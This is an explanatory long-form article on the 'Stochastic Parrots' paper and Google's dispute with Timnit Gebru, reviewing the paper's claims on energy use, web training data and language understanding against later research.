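# The "Stochastic Parrots" Paper and Google's Internal Review Dispute with Timnit Gebru

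## What was the paper, and how did it come to be written?

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" is a research paper about the risks of building ever larger language models, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots. It was already famous when the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) published it in March 2021. In November 2020, Google had told the authors on its staff to withdraw the paper or remove their names. The dispute that followed ended in early December with the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics research team. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned.

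### Language models and their growth to 2021

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict strings of text. Given some text, the system estimates how likely each possible word (or character, or longer string) is to come next or to fill a gap. Bender's slides for a later talk on the paper (*On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, 2022) use the example "What word comes ___?" A model might give "next" a probability of 70 percent, "first" 10 percent and "banana" nearly zero (these figures are invented). To write a longer passage, the system picks one of the likely words, adds it to the string and predicts again. Some models, including Google's BERT, learn instead from gaps with text on both sides, as in "What word ___ here?"

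The model learns these probabilities in training. A computer goes through a large body of text, the training data, and compares the model's predictions with the actual words. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the correct word would get a slightly higher probability next time. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because it already contains the correct words. Developers can therefore use as much text as they can collect, and the web is the easiest place to collect it.

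Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed language models in 1949, and by the early 1980s engineers were using them in speech recognition and translation systems. Those early models usually used five words of context or fewer. Later neural networks did better, but Bender and colleagues note that one common type, the LSTM, gained little from extra parameters. The Transformer, a network design from 2017, kept improving as developers added both parameters and text. Developers also needed very few examples, sometimes none, to adapt a trained Transformer to tasks like summarizing or answering questions.

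So there was a good reason to build bigger, and several companies did. Bender and colleagues list twelve models from 2019 to 2021. Six of them are enough to show the trend:

| Year | Model | Developer | Parameters | Multiple of BERT | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT | Google | 340 million | 1 | 16 GB |
| 2019 | MegatronLM | NVIDIA | 8.3 billion | 24 | 174 GB |
| 2020 | T-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | 50 | 174 GB |
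| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 510 | 570 GB |
| 2020 | GShard | Google | 600 billion | 1,800 | not given |
| 2021 | Switch-C | Google | 1.57 trillion | 4,600 | 745 GB |

From BERT to Switch-C, the number of parameters grew about 4,600-fold, while the training text grew about 47-fold by file size. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words and GPT-3 on almost half a trillion.

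Switch-C dates from 2021, after the authors had submitted their first draft, so GShard is the largest model in the table that existed when they were writing. Some researchers were also working to make models smaller. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, has only 66 million parameters. Bender and colleagues acknowledge this work but point out that the compressed models still rely on large amounts of data and processing.

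### Google's stake

Google had more riding on this technology than most companies. Its researchers invented the Transformer, as MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* pointed out, and three of the six models above are Google's. In October 2019 the company announced that it was adding BERT to its search engine. Abril (2019), in *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here’s How*, quoted Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search, calling language understanding "key to everything we're doing on search." When a reporter at the launch asked whether the advertising team also used BERT, a search executive was sure that it must.

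According to KVIA's *How one employee’s exit shook Google and the AI industry*, a syndicated CNN Business story, Google began using this kind of AI in late 2019 on one in ten English-language queries from US users. Nearly a year later, Google was using it on almost all English queries and on queries in dozens of other languages.

BERT, the model then running in Google Search, was small by the standards of 2020, though. A warning about size applied less to it than to the successors Google's researchers were building.

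### The authors and the draft

Gebru had trained as an electrical engineer and earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. She became widely known in 2018 for a study with Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photo. The software was nearly perfect for white men and highly inaccurate for Black women, apparently because the photos used to develop such systems overrepresented men and white people. Gebru then worked at Microsoft on a proposal called Datasheets for Datasets. Electronics makers publish a standard sheet of facts about each component, and she wanted AI developers to do the same for their data. Language models trained on half a trillion words of web text fell far short of that standard.

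Gebru joined Google in September 2018 to co-lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images in words, had founded the team the year before. Its dozen or so members published research and advised other parts of the company.

By mid-2020 GPT-3 had drawn wide press coverage, and the Ethical AI team had begun to research the possible downsides of such systems. Simonite reports that Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, had encouraged Gebru to think about them. Simonite also reports that in September Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of the technology. Nobody had invited their team, although two other groups working on "responsible AI" attended.

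On September 8, 2020, Gebru sent a private Twitter message to Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington whom she knew mainly online. She asked whether Bender had written anything on the ethics of large language models or could recommend something. "Sorry, I haven't!" Bender replied, according to messages that CNN's reporters saw, but within minutes she sent a list of ideas. They included the "Carbon cost of creating the damn things" and hype, meaning claims that the systems understand language when they don't. Both became sections of the paper. Gebru explained that she was trying to get Google to consider the ethical implications of these models, and Bender suggested that they write something together.

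Bender (2022) gives the dates of the paper's drafting and submission in *When the media comes calling*. On September 10 she sent Gebru an outline and proposed aiming for the FAccT deadline of October 7. Angelina McMillan-Major, a PhD student at Bender's university, joined the same day. On September 15 Gebru brought in four colleagues from the Ethical AI team. The paper cleared Google's internal approval process, and the group submitted it on the day of the deadline, 29 days after the first message.

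Seven people therefore did the work, and Bender names them all in her slides:

- Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major, of the University of Washington
- Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson, all then at Google

Bender credits the group's pooled knowledge for how quickly they wrote the paper. The discussion of training data supports this, since it covers two subjects that members of the group had already studied. Hutchinson and Prabhakaran had recently studied how language models treat mentions of disability, and Díaz had worked on how older bloggers write about ageism.

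The published version lists only four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether," a joking pseudonym for Mitchell. A note at the end says the paper had seven authors, some of whom were required by their employer to remove their names. Press reports from December 2020 differ on the number. MIT Technology Review reported six collaborators, and the breakdown in Fortune (2020) on December 9 also came to six. WIRED and a December 3 story in Fortune (2020) correctly reported seven. Bender had asked MIT Technology Review not to name the Google coauthors, for fear of repercussions, which probably added to the confusion.

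The authors do not seem to have agreed on how provocative their paper was. They sent it to more than 30 researchers for comment, in addition to the conference's peer review, because they thought it was "likely to ruffle some feathers," as Bender told CNN. They deliberately included people they expected to upset. Mitchell thought the project was worthwhile but expected people to find it boring.

### What kind of paper it is

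"Stochastic Parrots" surveys other researchers' findings about the risks of large language models and argues for what the field should do next. It reports no experiments or analysis of new data. Most of its individual findings therefore depend on the earlier studies it cites, though the authors chose which findings to include and drew their own conclusions. The draft that journalists saw in December 2020 had 128 references, and the published version has 158.

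They sort the risks into four groups:

- Training large models takes so much electricity and money that it shuts out researchers with fewer resources, while the environmental damage falls mostly on people who are least likely to benefit.
- Text scraped from the web overrepresents the views of dominant groups and contains a good deal of prejudice, and the datasets have become too large for anyone to know what is in them.
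- Researchers are putting their effort into beating tests of language understanding with systems that, in the authors' view, do not understand language, and that effort is lost to other approaches.
- People readily take fluent machine-written text for the words of someone who means them, so it can spread stereotypes and abuse, help extremists recruit, or hide a translation error until somebody gets hurt.

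The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from the discussion of that last group and describes a system that produces fluent text without reference to meaning.

"Stochastic Parrots" mostly recommends steps to take before building anything. Researchers should first weigh the environmental impact and financial cost, and they should report energy use and efficiency along with accuracy. They should choose their data deliberately and budget for documenting it. They should hold "pre-mortems," in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backward to the causes. They should identify the people a system might affect, including those who will never use it, and consult them early in the design. The field should also put more effort into research that does not depend on ever larger models.

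"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" does not propose a maximum number of parameters. Its closest answer to the question in its title is that developers should collect only as much training data as they can thoroughly document within their budget. Following this rule would have prevented OpenAI from assembling GPT-3's training data the way it did, or at least made the process far more expensive.

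Some early readers complained that the paper was one-sided because it focused on risks and gave little space to benefits. Bender responded in an early 2021 Tech Brew interview, *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper*. She said that most work on language models discussed only the benefits, and that she and her co-authors had set out to bring the risks together. She added that a language model is not a specific application, so nobody can weigh its benefits against its risks without knowing what people will use it for.

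That is a fair defense of the survey, but it works less well for the position. "Stochastic Parrots" advocates that the field "backs off from the path of ever larger LMs," and whether that is good advice depends on what the field would give up. The paper considers this for automatic speech recognition, which provides captions for deaf and hard of hearing people and had improved partly thanks to language models. It argues that the largest models were too slow for live captioning anyway, and that there may be other ways to improve speech recognition. If large models turned out to be essential, it suggests keeping them for that purpose while limiting the harm from machine-written text, perhaps through regulation or watermarks that would make the text detectable. The paper does not discuss any other benefit at comparable length.

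## What did the paper say about energy use and undocumented data, and was it right?

The part of "Stochastic Parrots" on energy takes up little more than a page, and its main figures come from one earlier study. Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, estimated what it cost to train several language-processing models. Bender and colleagues took two results from it:

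- Training a Transformer with neural architecture search emitted an estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year.
- The search improved English-to-German translation by 0.1 points on BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's translation matches human ones. The computing cost about $150,000.

Neural architecture search is an automated way to find a better model design. A program trains thousands of variants, drops the weak ones early and keeps the best.

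The environmental argument is mostly about fairness. Bender and colleagues ask whether it is fair that people facing rising seas in the Maldives or floods in Sudan should bear the environmental harm from ever larger English models. Nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They argue that renewable energy does not solve the problem, because a data center that uses green power leaves less of it for other uses.

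### The 284-tonne estimate

The first figure was wrong by a factor of almost 90. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues corrected it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* in April 2021, a month after "Stochastic Parrots" appeared. Most of them worked at Google, and they included the researchers who had run the search and Jeff Dean, who had complained that the draft of "Stochastic Parrots" ignored work on efficiency.

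Bender and colleagues write that Strubell's team trained the model with this search, but the team only estimated the search's emissions from Google's published description. They knew that the search had taken 979 million training steps, and they assumed that each was as demanding as a step in training a full-size Transformer, which ran on eight GPUs (the graphics chips commonly used for AI). They then added 58 percent for cooling and other overhead and converted the total energy use to emissions using the US average for electricity.

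Google's researchers had actually searched with a smaller stand-in model and scaled up only the winning designs. The smaller model took less than half as long for each training step. It also processed an eighth as much text at a time, so one GPU could do the work of eight. Accounting for both differences cut the estimate by a factor of 18.7, to 15.2 tonnes.

Patterson and colleagues then replaced the hypothetical hardware with what Google had actually used. Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, finished the job in far fewer hours, and its data center in Georgia had an overhead of only 10 percent. That brought the total down to 3.2 tonnes.

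| Estimate | Chip-hours | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size model, average US data center | 2.2 million (GPU) | 284 tonnes |
| Smaller model, average US data center | 117,000 (GPU) | 15.2 tonnes |
| Smaller model, Google's chips and data center | 33,000 (TPU) | 3.2 tonnes |

The electricity in Georgia was slightly dirtier than the US average, so none of the reduction comes from Google's purchases of clean power. The search emitted less than an average person does in a year.

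Google had an interest in this result, but Patterson and colleagues show their full calculations and thank Emma Strubell for suggestions on the paper. They also accept some of the blame, because Google's original paper had scattered the necessary details across several subsections.

The $150,000 figure is better supported. Strubell and colleagues based it on 32,623 hours of TPU time, almost exactly what Google used. But it is the top of their range, which starts at $44,000 for cheaper computing that the provider can interrupt. It is also the price of a single result, so we can't tell from it what the next 0.1 points would cost.

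"Stochastic Parrots" could not have included the correction, which came out after the paper. Bender and colleagues could have used it in their September 2022 slides, but those still give the figure of 284 tonnes without comment.

### What large models actually used

Even if the estimate had been right, it was an odd choice for a paper about large language models. The Transformer in question had 213 million parameters, fewer than BERT. Strubell and colleagues estimated that training it once, without the search, emitted about 87 kilograms. Developers also do not repeat such a search for every model, since they can reuse the design it finds, as Google did for a chatbot called Meena.

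Patterson and colleagues also worked out the energy and emissions of five models that were much larger:

| Model | Parameters | Energy (megawatt-hours) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | 2.6 billion | 232 | 96 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 86 | 47 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 1,287 | 552 |
| GShard | 619 billion | 24 | 5 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.5 trillion | 179 | 72 |

GPT-3's emissions were nearly twice the discredited figure, and about as much as 110 average people emit in a year. The concern about emissions was therefore reasonable, and GPT-3 would have been a better example than the one in the paper. "Stochastic Parrots" could hardly have used it, because OpenAI supplied some of the necessary data only in February 2021, after the paper's final deadline.

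But the same table contradicts a premise of the paper, that "environmental impact scales with model size." GShard has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3, yet training it took less than a fiftieth of the energy. For each piece of text, GShard uses only 0.25 percent of its parameters, while GPT-3 uses all of them. All else being equal, a larger model of GPT-3's type does have a greater environmental impact, but size is a poor guide to impact across different designs, chips and power grids.

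These figures cover the final training run but not the failed attempts before it or the manufacture of the chips. However, Patterson and colleagues point out that four of these models together would have made up less than 0.005 percent of Google's energy use in 2019.

GShard, a translation model covering 100 languages, improved most on the languages with the least training text. Yoruba, for example, gained more than Spanish. This partly answers the fairness objection that larger models only help people who already have good technology. That answer is weaker for GPT-3, which used by far the most energy and was trained on text that was 93 percent English. Better translation also does not compensate people for floods made worse by climate change.

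Patterson and colleagues make much the same recommendations as Bender and her coauthors did earlier. They want researchers to publish their energy use and conferences to reward efficiency, and they accept that expensive training shuts many researchers out.

### Everyday use

"Stochastic Parrots" briefly warns that once a company puts a model into a product, running it may use far more energy than training it. In that case, it could make sense to use more energy in training to get a model that needs less to run. This warning has turned out to matter more than the 284 tonnes. There was already evidence for it. Patterson and colleagues cite an estimate by the chipmaker NVIDIA that running finished models made up 80 to 90 percent of the computing work in machine learning.

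In August 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, including idle machines and data-center overhead. A microwave oven uses about that much in a second. At a billion such prompts a day (a round number for illustration), Gemini would use as much energy in less than six days as it took to train GPT-3. Google did not publish the number of prompts, so the total cannot be calculated from this figure. The median is also a poor guide to the energy used by the most demanding requests, such as long, multi-step tasks carried out by an AI agent.

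Data-center energy use has grown more than Google's researchers expected. Patterson and colleagues wrote that the "long-feared explosion" in this energy use had not happened, citing growth of only 6 percent since 2010 while computing capacity rose by 550 percent. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and that this would more than double by 2030. Much of that electricity goes to ordinary computing, but the agency named AI as the most important reason for the growth.

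Bender and her coauthors were right to expect a serious energy problem, but their figure for it was wrong, and they focused mostly on training.

### How web text narrows

Bender and colleagues argue that even a dataset as big as the web isn't guaranteed to represent nearly everyone, because some people are lost at every stage between having an opinion and appearing in a training set.

1. **Getting online.** Internet users are younger than the general population and more often live in rich countries.
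2. **Contributing.** A 2016 survey found that 67 percent of US Reddit users were men and 64 percent were aged 18 to 29. In surveys of Wikipedia's editors, only 8.8 to 15 percent were women or girls.
3. **Staying.** Harassment drives people away, and moderators do not always help. One researcher documented cases in which Twitter suspended people who had received death threats while the accounts that sent the threats stayed up.
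4. **Being found.** Collection methods favor pages with many links. Some older people prefer to write about age discrimination on small blogs, which a crawler is less likely to reach.
5. **Passing the filter.** Developers discard text they consider useless or offensive, and some of it comes from the groups that were scarce to begin with.

Reddit matters here because OpenAI built the training data for GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, from pages that Reddit users had linked to. For GPT-3, it trained a filter to pick out web pages that resembled those pages, Wikipedia articles or books. The survey therefore describes the people who chose the pages, who could be quite different from the people who wrote them.

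The main example for the last stage is the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), a dataset that Google used to train T5 and the Switch Transformer. Its makers removed any page containing a word from a list of about 400 "Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words." Most of the words relate to sex, and a few are racial slurs or white supremacist terms. Bender and colleagues predicted that this filter would also remove harmless pages by and for LGBTQ people, because the list includes words like "twink" that gay men use about themselves.

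"Stochastic Parrots" concludes that white supremacist, misogynistic and ageist views are more common in the training data than in the general population. This goes further than the surveys can support. A website full of young men is unrepresentative, but we can't infer from that how many of its pages are misogynistic. Other studies cited in the paper do show that models pick up prejudice. One found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words, and another found 63,000 documents from banned Reddit forums in GPT-2's training data. Neither study compared the data with the views of the general population.

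### Value-lock and documentation debt

"Stochastic Parrots" also warned of "value-lock", the risk that a system built on a language model keeps outdated attitudes from its training text after society has moved on. Its example is Black Lives Matter. As the movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered police shootings of Black people faster and more fully, and they went back to improve articles on earlier cases. A model trained on the old articles would have missed these changes.

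Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up. That doubt now looks wrong, since leading developers release new models several times a year. They also mentioned a cheaper option, fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, carefully chosen dataset. Their 2022 slides cite a study of this method as a "partial proof of concept." But neither retraining nor fine-tuning helps with a movement that journalists ignored, because there is little text about it to learn from.

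Finding problems like these requires knowing what is in the data. Developers build up "documentation debt" when they collect a dataset without recording its contents and it becomes too large to document afterward. Testing the finished model is only a partial substitute, because testers have to think of a group before they can check for prejudice against it, and their automatic tools can be biased too. One widely used toxicity detector gave higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mentioned certain minorities.

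Hence the authors' rule that developers should collect only what they can document.

### What the blocklist removed

Within weeks of publication, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) had tested the prediction about C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They rebuilt the dataset with and without the word list and compared the two versions. Filtering with the list removed about 30 million documents, which held a fifth of the text.

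The researchers sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Of the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientation were the most likely to get a page removed. The researchers read 50 of the removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay." They judged 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages to be neither offensive nor sexual. So the list caught much of what it was meant to catch, but it also removed many harmless pages.

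The results for dialect were more lopsided. Dodge and colleagues used a program to assign each document to the variety of English it most resembled:

| Variety of English | Share removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

After filtering, African American English made up 0.07 percent of the documents. The program that classified the documents by variety of English was trained on tweets, which are less formal than web pages, so I would not rely on the exact percentages. But the gap is large enough that it would remain even with considerable error.

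The study was not entirely independent. Margaret Mitchell co-wrote it, as did William Agnew, whom "Stochastic Parrots" credits with the observation about "twink." The team did release its data, so others could check the work.

The audit also found that the biggest single source of text in C4 was Google's patent site. More than a tenth of the patents came from countries whose patent offices require a language other than English, so much of that text was probably machine-translated. The dataset also contained questions from tests that researchers use to evaluate language models, so a model trained on it could do well on those tests by memorizing the answers.

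All this supports the case for documentation, but it also weakens the claim that a huge dataset can't be documented once it exists. A team of eight learned a lot about C4's 365 million documents after the dataset was built. They could do so because C4's makers had published the scripts for rebuilding it, though just running those scripts cost thousands of dollars. Nobody outside OpenAI could do the same for GPT-3's training data because OpenAI had not released it, so secrecy was at least as big an obstacle to documentation as size.

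Training data is still often poorly documented. In the 2022 slides, the answer to whether documentation had become more common is "Yes, but…" Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main web domains they scraped. For models already on the market at that point, the deadline is August 2027. The summaries are far less detailed than the C4 audit and would not show which dialects a filter had removed. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, companies averaged 40 points out of 100 in 2025, down from 58 the year before, although the researchers had changed the criteria in between. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed the least about.

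### Is size the problem?

Yoav Goldberg, a computer scientist who specializes in language processing, agreed with most of the paper and told people to read it. But in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, Goldberg (2021) argues that the question in the paper's title, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", is the wrong one. A small model can also waste energy, learn from terrible data and produce racist text. If people believe that size is the danger, they may use small models carelessly.

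The figures for GShard and GPT-3 support Goldberg on energy. On data, Gebru replied on social media that she and her co-authors counted the amount of training data as part of a model's size, and the paper's introduction does define size that way. Goldberg answered that the paper shows only that a lot of data doesn't guarantee diversity or quality, not that a lot of data is bad.

This seems right about prejudice, but it doesn't account for documentation, which size itself makes harder. Ten times as much text takes far more work to check, whatever its quality. A reader commenting on Goldberg's essay made the related point that larger models are harder to study, partly because researchers need more expensive hardware to run them.

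Another reader there pointed out that a small dataset can easily leave out small groups altogether. His example was a set of 1,000 German credit records often used in fairness research. A sample of that size would probably include none of Germany's Sorbs, a Slavic minority of about 60,000 people. He added that choosing texts by hand replaces the biases of the web with those of whoever does the choosing. Bender and her coauthors want curators to seek out underrepresented communities, which would help keep small groups from being left out, but they say little about the curators' own biases.

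### Is the paper one-sided?

Goldberg also objects on political grounds that the authors assume a language model should reflect the world as they would like it to be. He thinks it is equally legitimate to want a model that reflects its training text, including slurs. For example, a historian may want to study the prejudices of a period, and a program for detecting abuse has to recognize abusive words.

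Several readers replied to Goldberg that the paper describes what can go wrong and doesn't prescribe how every model must behave. He accepted that people might read it that way, though he had not. The section on training data supports their reading. Bender and colleagues object to the C4 word list partly because it removes text in which people reclaim slurs, which suggests that they don't want those words eliminated. They ask developers to choose their data knowingly, and a historian using a well-documented archive would meet that request.

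Michael Lissack, a philosopher of science, attacked the paper more harshly in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which he based on the leaked draft. He says the paper raises important questions but passes off advocacy as research. He lists twelve assumptions that he thinks a reader must share to accept the paper's conclusions. One is that an action is fair only if it also benefits the worst off, an idea he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. Another is that some people are wise enough to decide what a model should be trained on.

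Lissack also complains that the draft gives the environmental impact of models without saying how often it occurs or what people get in return. This is his best point, and the architecture search illustrates it well because the search was done once and later saved energy. Patterson and colleagues estimate that using the resulting design for Meena alone avoided about 48 tonnes of emissions, 15 times what the search had produced.

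His other charges are weaker. He says that presenting advocacy as research "borders on fraud" and brings up Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who invented his data. Leaving out the other side of an argument is much less serious than inventing data, and readers can check the sources for themselves. The abstract announces recommendations, so it is hard to mistake the paper for a neutral report. In their 2022 slides, the authors call it a "survey/position paper," a label that would have helped on the paper's first page.

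## What does "stochastic parrot" mean, and does the description hold?

"Stochastic" means random, following probabilities. Bender and colleagues use the phrase for a language model that stitches together pieces of language from its training data according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning." Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had earlier written of "randomized parrots" in an email, and the philosopher Regina Rini had written of a "statistical parrot." In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, Bender calls her phrase "a way to make vivid the notion" that these systems do not understand.

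### The argument

The authors take about two pages to reach the phrase. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. A language pairs form with meaning. Form is the string of letters or sounds. Meaning connects it to something outside language, such as what the speaker is trying to convey (the "communicative intent").
2. Developers train language models on form alone. The training data contains what people wrote but not what they were trying to convey.
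3. The output therefore has no communicative intent behind it. It also doesn't draw on a model of the world or of the reader's state of mind.
4. Readers supply what is missing. To understand even a stranger, people form a picture of who is speaking and what that person wants to say, and they read machine-written text the same way.
5. Fluent output is therefore misleading, because readers take its coherence as a sign that somebody means it.
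6. Nobody has to answer for it. Human speakers are responsible for whether their statements are true, but machine-written text can enter a conversation with no such person behind it.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" cites a case of harm from machine translation. A Palestinian man wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and Israeli police arrested him after translation software turned it into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. The paper acknowledges that the man's post had intent behind it. The problem was that the translation looked like something a person might have written. According to the paper, large models will probably make such errors harder to spot, since a long, coherent passage gives the reader fewer hints that something has gone wrong.

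### The octopus

The first two steps come from *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), a 2020 paper that appeared three months before the group submitted "Stochastic Parrots." In it, Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I. This is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that someone can use e to convey. They define understanding e as working out i.

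Listeners work out what a speaker means with the help of a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, which stays the same in every use. If a photographer asks you to "do a Napoleon," the conventional meaning only tells you that the name refers to a French emperor. You need the situation to understand that you should put your hand inside your coat. A model trained only on expressions gets examples from E but none of either relation.

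To show what follows from this, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will reply to almost anything. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

Small talk goes well. Next, A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. O has never seen a coconut or a rope, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she makes sense of the reply herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. O has nothing useful to offer. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a version of this question, it continued with "You're not going to get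 away with this!"

The story supports two conclusions. The first, that O could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, seems right. The second is that O's replies would eventually give it away. Bender and Koller argue that people always have new things to say, so O would have to memorize infinitely many replies. This prediction was wrong. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears and catapults, including in situations that nobody has described before. They have read far more about both than O did, but Bender and Koller also argue that more text would not help.

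### BERT and the word "not"

"Stochastic Parrots" also cites experiments, the most striking by Niven and Kao (2019) in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. They studied a test in which each question gives a claim and a reason, and the system must choose which of two statements makes the reason support the claim. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right choice is "Other search engines don't redirect to Google," and the wrong one is "All other search engines redirect to Google."

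BERT's best run scored 77 percent, only three points below the average for people without training. Niven and Kao doubted that it could know enough about search engines and monopolies to do this. They found that the word "not" helped predict many of the answers. When only one of the two statements contained it, that statement was correct 61 percent of the time. They then trained BERT on the pairs of statements alone, without any claim or reason. BERT then had no argument to understand, but its best score was still 71 percent.

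To remove the cues, they added a copy of each question with the claim reversed, so that the wrong statement became the right one. Every telltale word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers.

| What BERT saw | Best run | Median run |
|---|---|---|
| Full question, original test | 77.0% | 71.2% |
| Only the two statements, original test | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Full question, balanced test | 53.3% | 50.5% |

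Guessing would score 50 percent. Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension."

This is strong evidence about BERT and this test. Bender and colleagues make a much broader claim, that "no actual language understanding is taking place" in such systems. BERT had 1,210 training questions for the task and is tiny by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. The more lasting lesson is that a high score is not evidence of understanding until somebody has ruled out shortcuts.

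### Does a model only recombine its training text?

People who call chatbots stochastic parrots may mean several things. A LessWrong post, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, sorts these meanings into types and argues that critics can switch from a refuted version to another without admitting it. The simplest version is that a model only recombines text it has seen.

This was a fair description of the early models, which simply counted what had followed the last few words in their training text. A Transformer has internal states that depend on the whole passage so far, and these can represent much more than which words tend to follow which. It does sometimes copy its training text, though that doesn't mean it only copies. Bender and colleagues cite a study that extracted personal information from a language model's training data and found that larger models were more vulnerable to this.

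Mathematics is a hard test of the description, because a model cannot copy a proof that does not exist. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a reasonably short path along the edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof. Gil Kalai, a mathematician who had long worked on the problem, discussed it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. The proof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step, so readers could not have just imagined that it was coherent.

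The disproof recombines familiar symbols and techniques, but so do proofs by human mathematicians. The claim that it is recombination is false in any sense that would not also apply to their work.

### Does a model have a model of the world?

Some of the first good evidence came from the board game Othello, in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small Transformer on millions of games, written as lists of moves, without giving it the rules or telling it that there was a board. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. It did so even when the researchers removed about a quarter of all possible games from the training data and tested it on those, which rules out simple memorization.

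The researchers then trained a second, smaller network to read the state of the board from the first network's internal activity. It got fewer than 2 percent of the squares wrong. The information might have been present without the model using it, so they changed the activity to flip a disc on the internal board. The model's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach.

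So a system trained only on strings can build a model of the world that produced them, at least when that world is a 64-square board whose state is fully determined by the list of moves. *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) presented evidence that the network computes the state of the board using many local rules instead of one general method.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic examined the internal activity of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found activity representing Texas before it answered "Austin." When they replaced this with the activity for California, the answer became "Sacramento." They also asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it." The model had activity for "rabbit" before it wrote the first word of the second line, and suppressing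 that activity produced a line ending in "habit." A model can therefore choose each word by probability and still prepare for a word several steps ahead.

Anthropic has an interest in showing that its product is sophisticated, and its researchers said that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But their interventions had specific results that are difficult to explain if the model contains only facts about which words go together.

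Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer who respects the paper, defends a more careful version of its claim. The paper denies that a language model's output is grounded in "any model of the world." Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, allows that a language model may be grounded in a model of its own closed world, made from the way people write, but not in the present state of ours. He argues that connecting it to live train data makes it more useful, but that the train's position still reaches it as text. This argument is slightly too broad, because it also applies to passengers, who usually learn from text that their train has left.

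### Meaning and intent

Bender and Koller's argument is stronger on intent, partly because it is less clear what evidence could settle the question. The main philosophical reply is that meaning doesn't depend on contact with things. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, note that people understand "justice," which is not an object anyone can point to, and "aphid-sized accordion," which does not exist. Their best example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of glass or be larger than a house, and we would still recognize them as stamps because people pay for them and use them to get letters delivered. On this view, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts (its "conceptual role"), and text contains a lot of information about those relations.

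The examples are good, but they weaken the octopus argument less than Piantadosi and Hill suggest. Bender and Koller require that there be an intent, not that every word refer to a physical object. They say explicitly that an intent can be about a bank account or a purely hypothetical world.

Piantadosi and Hill also address intent. They argue that models already have it if intending something means producing words from an internal representation of what they mean. If it means planning what the words will achieve, they considered it probable that large models do some of this implicitly. The rhyming experiment later gave them some support, although planning to end a line with "rabbit" is very different from wanting to tell somebody something.

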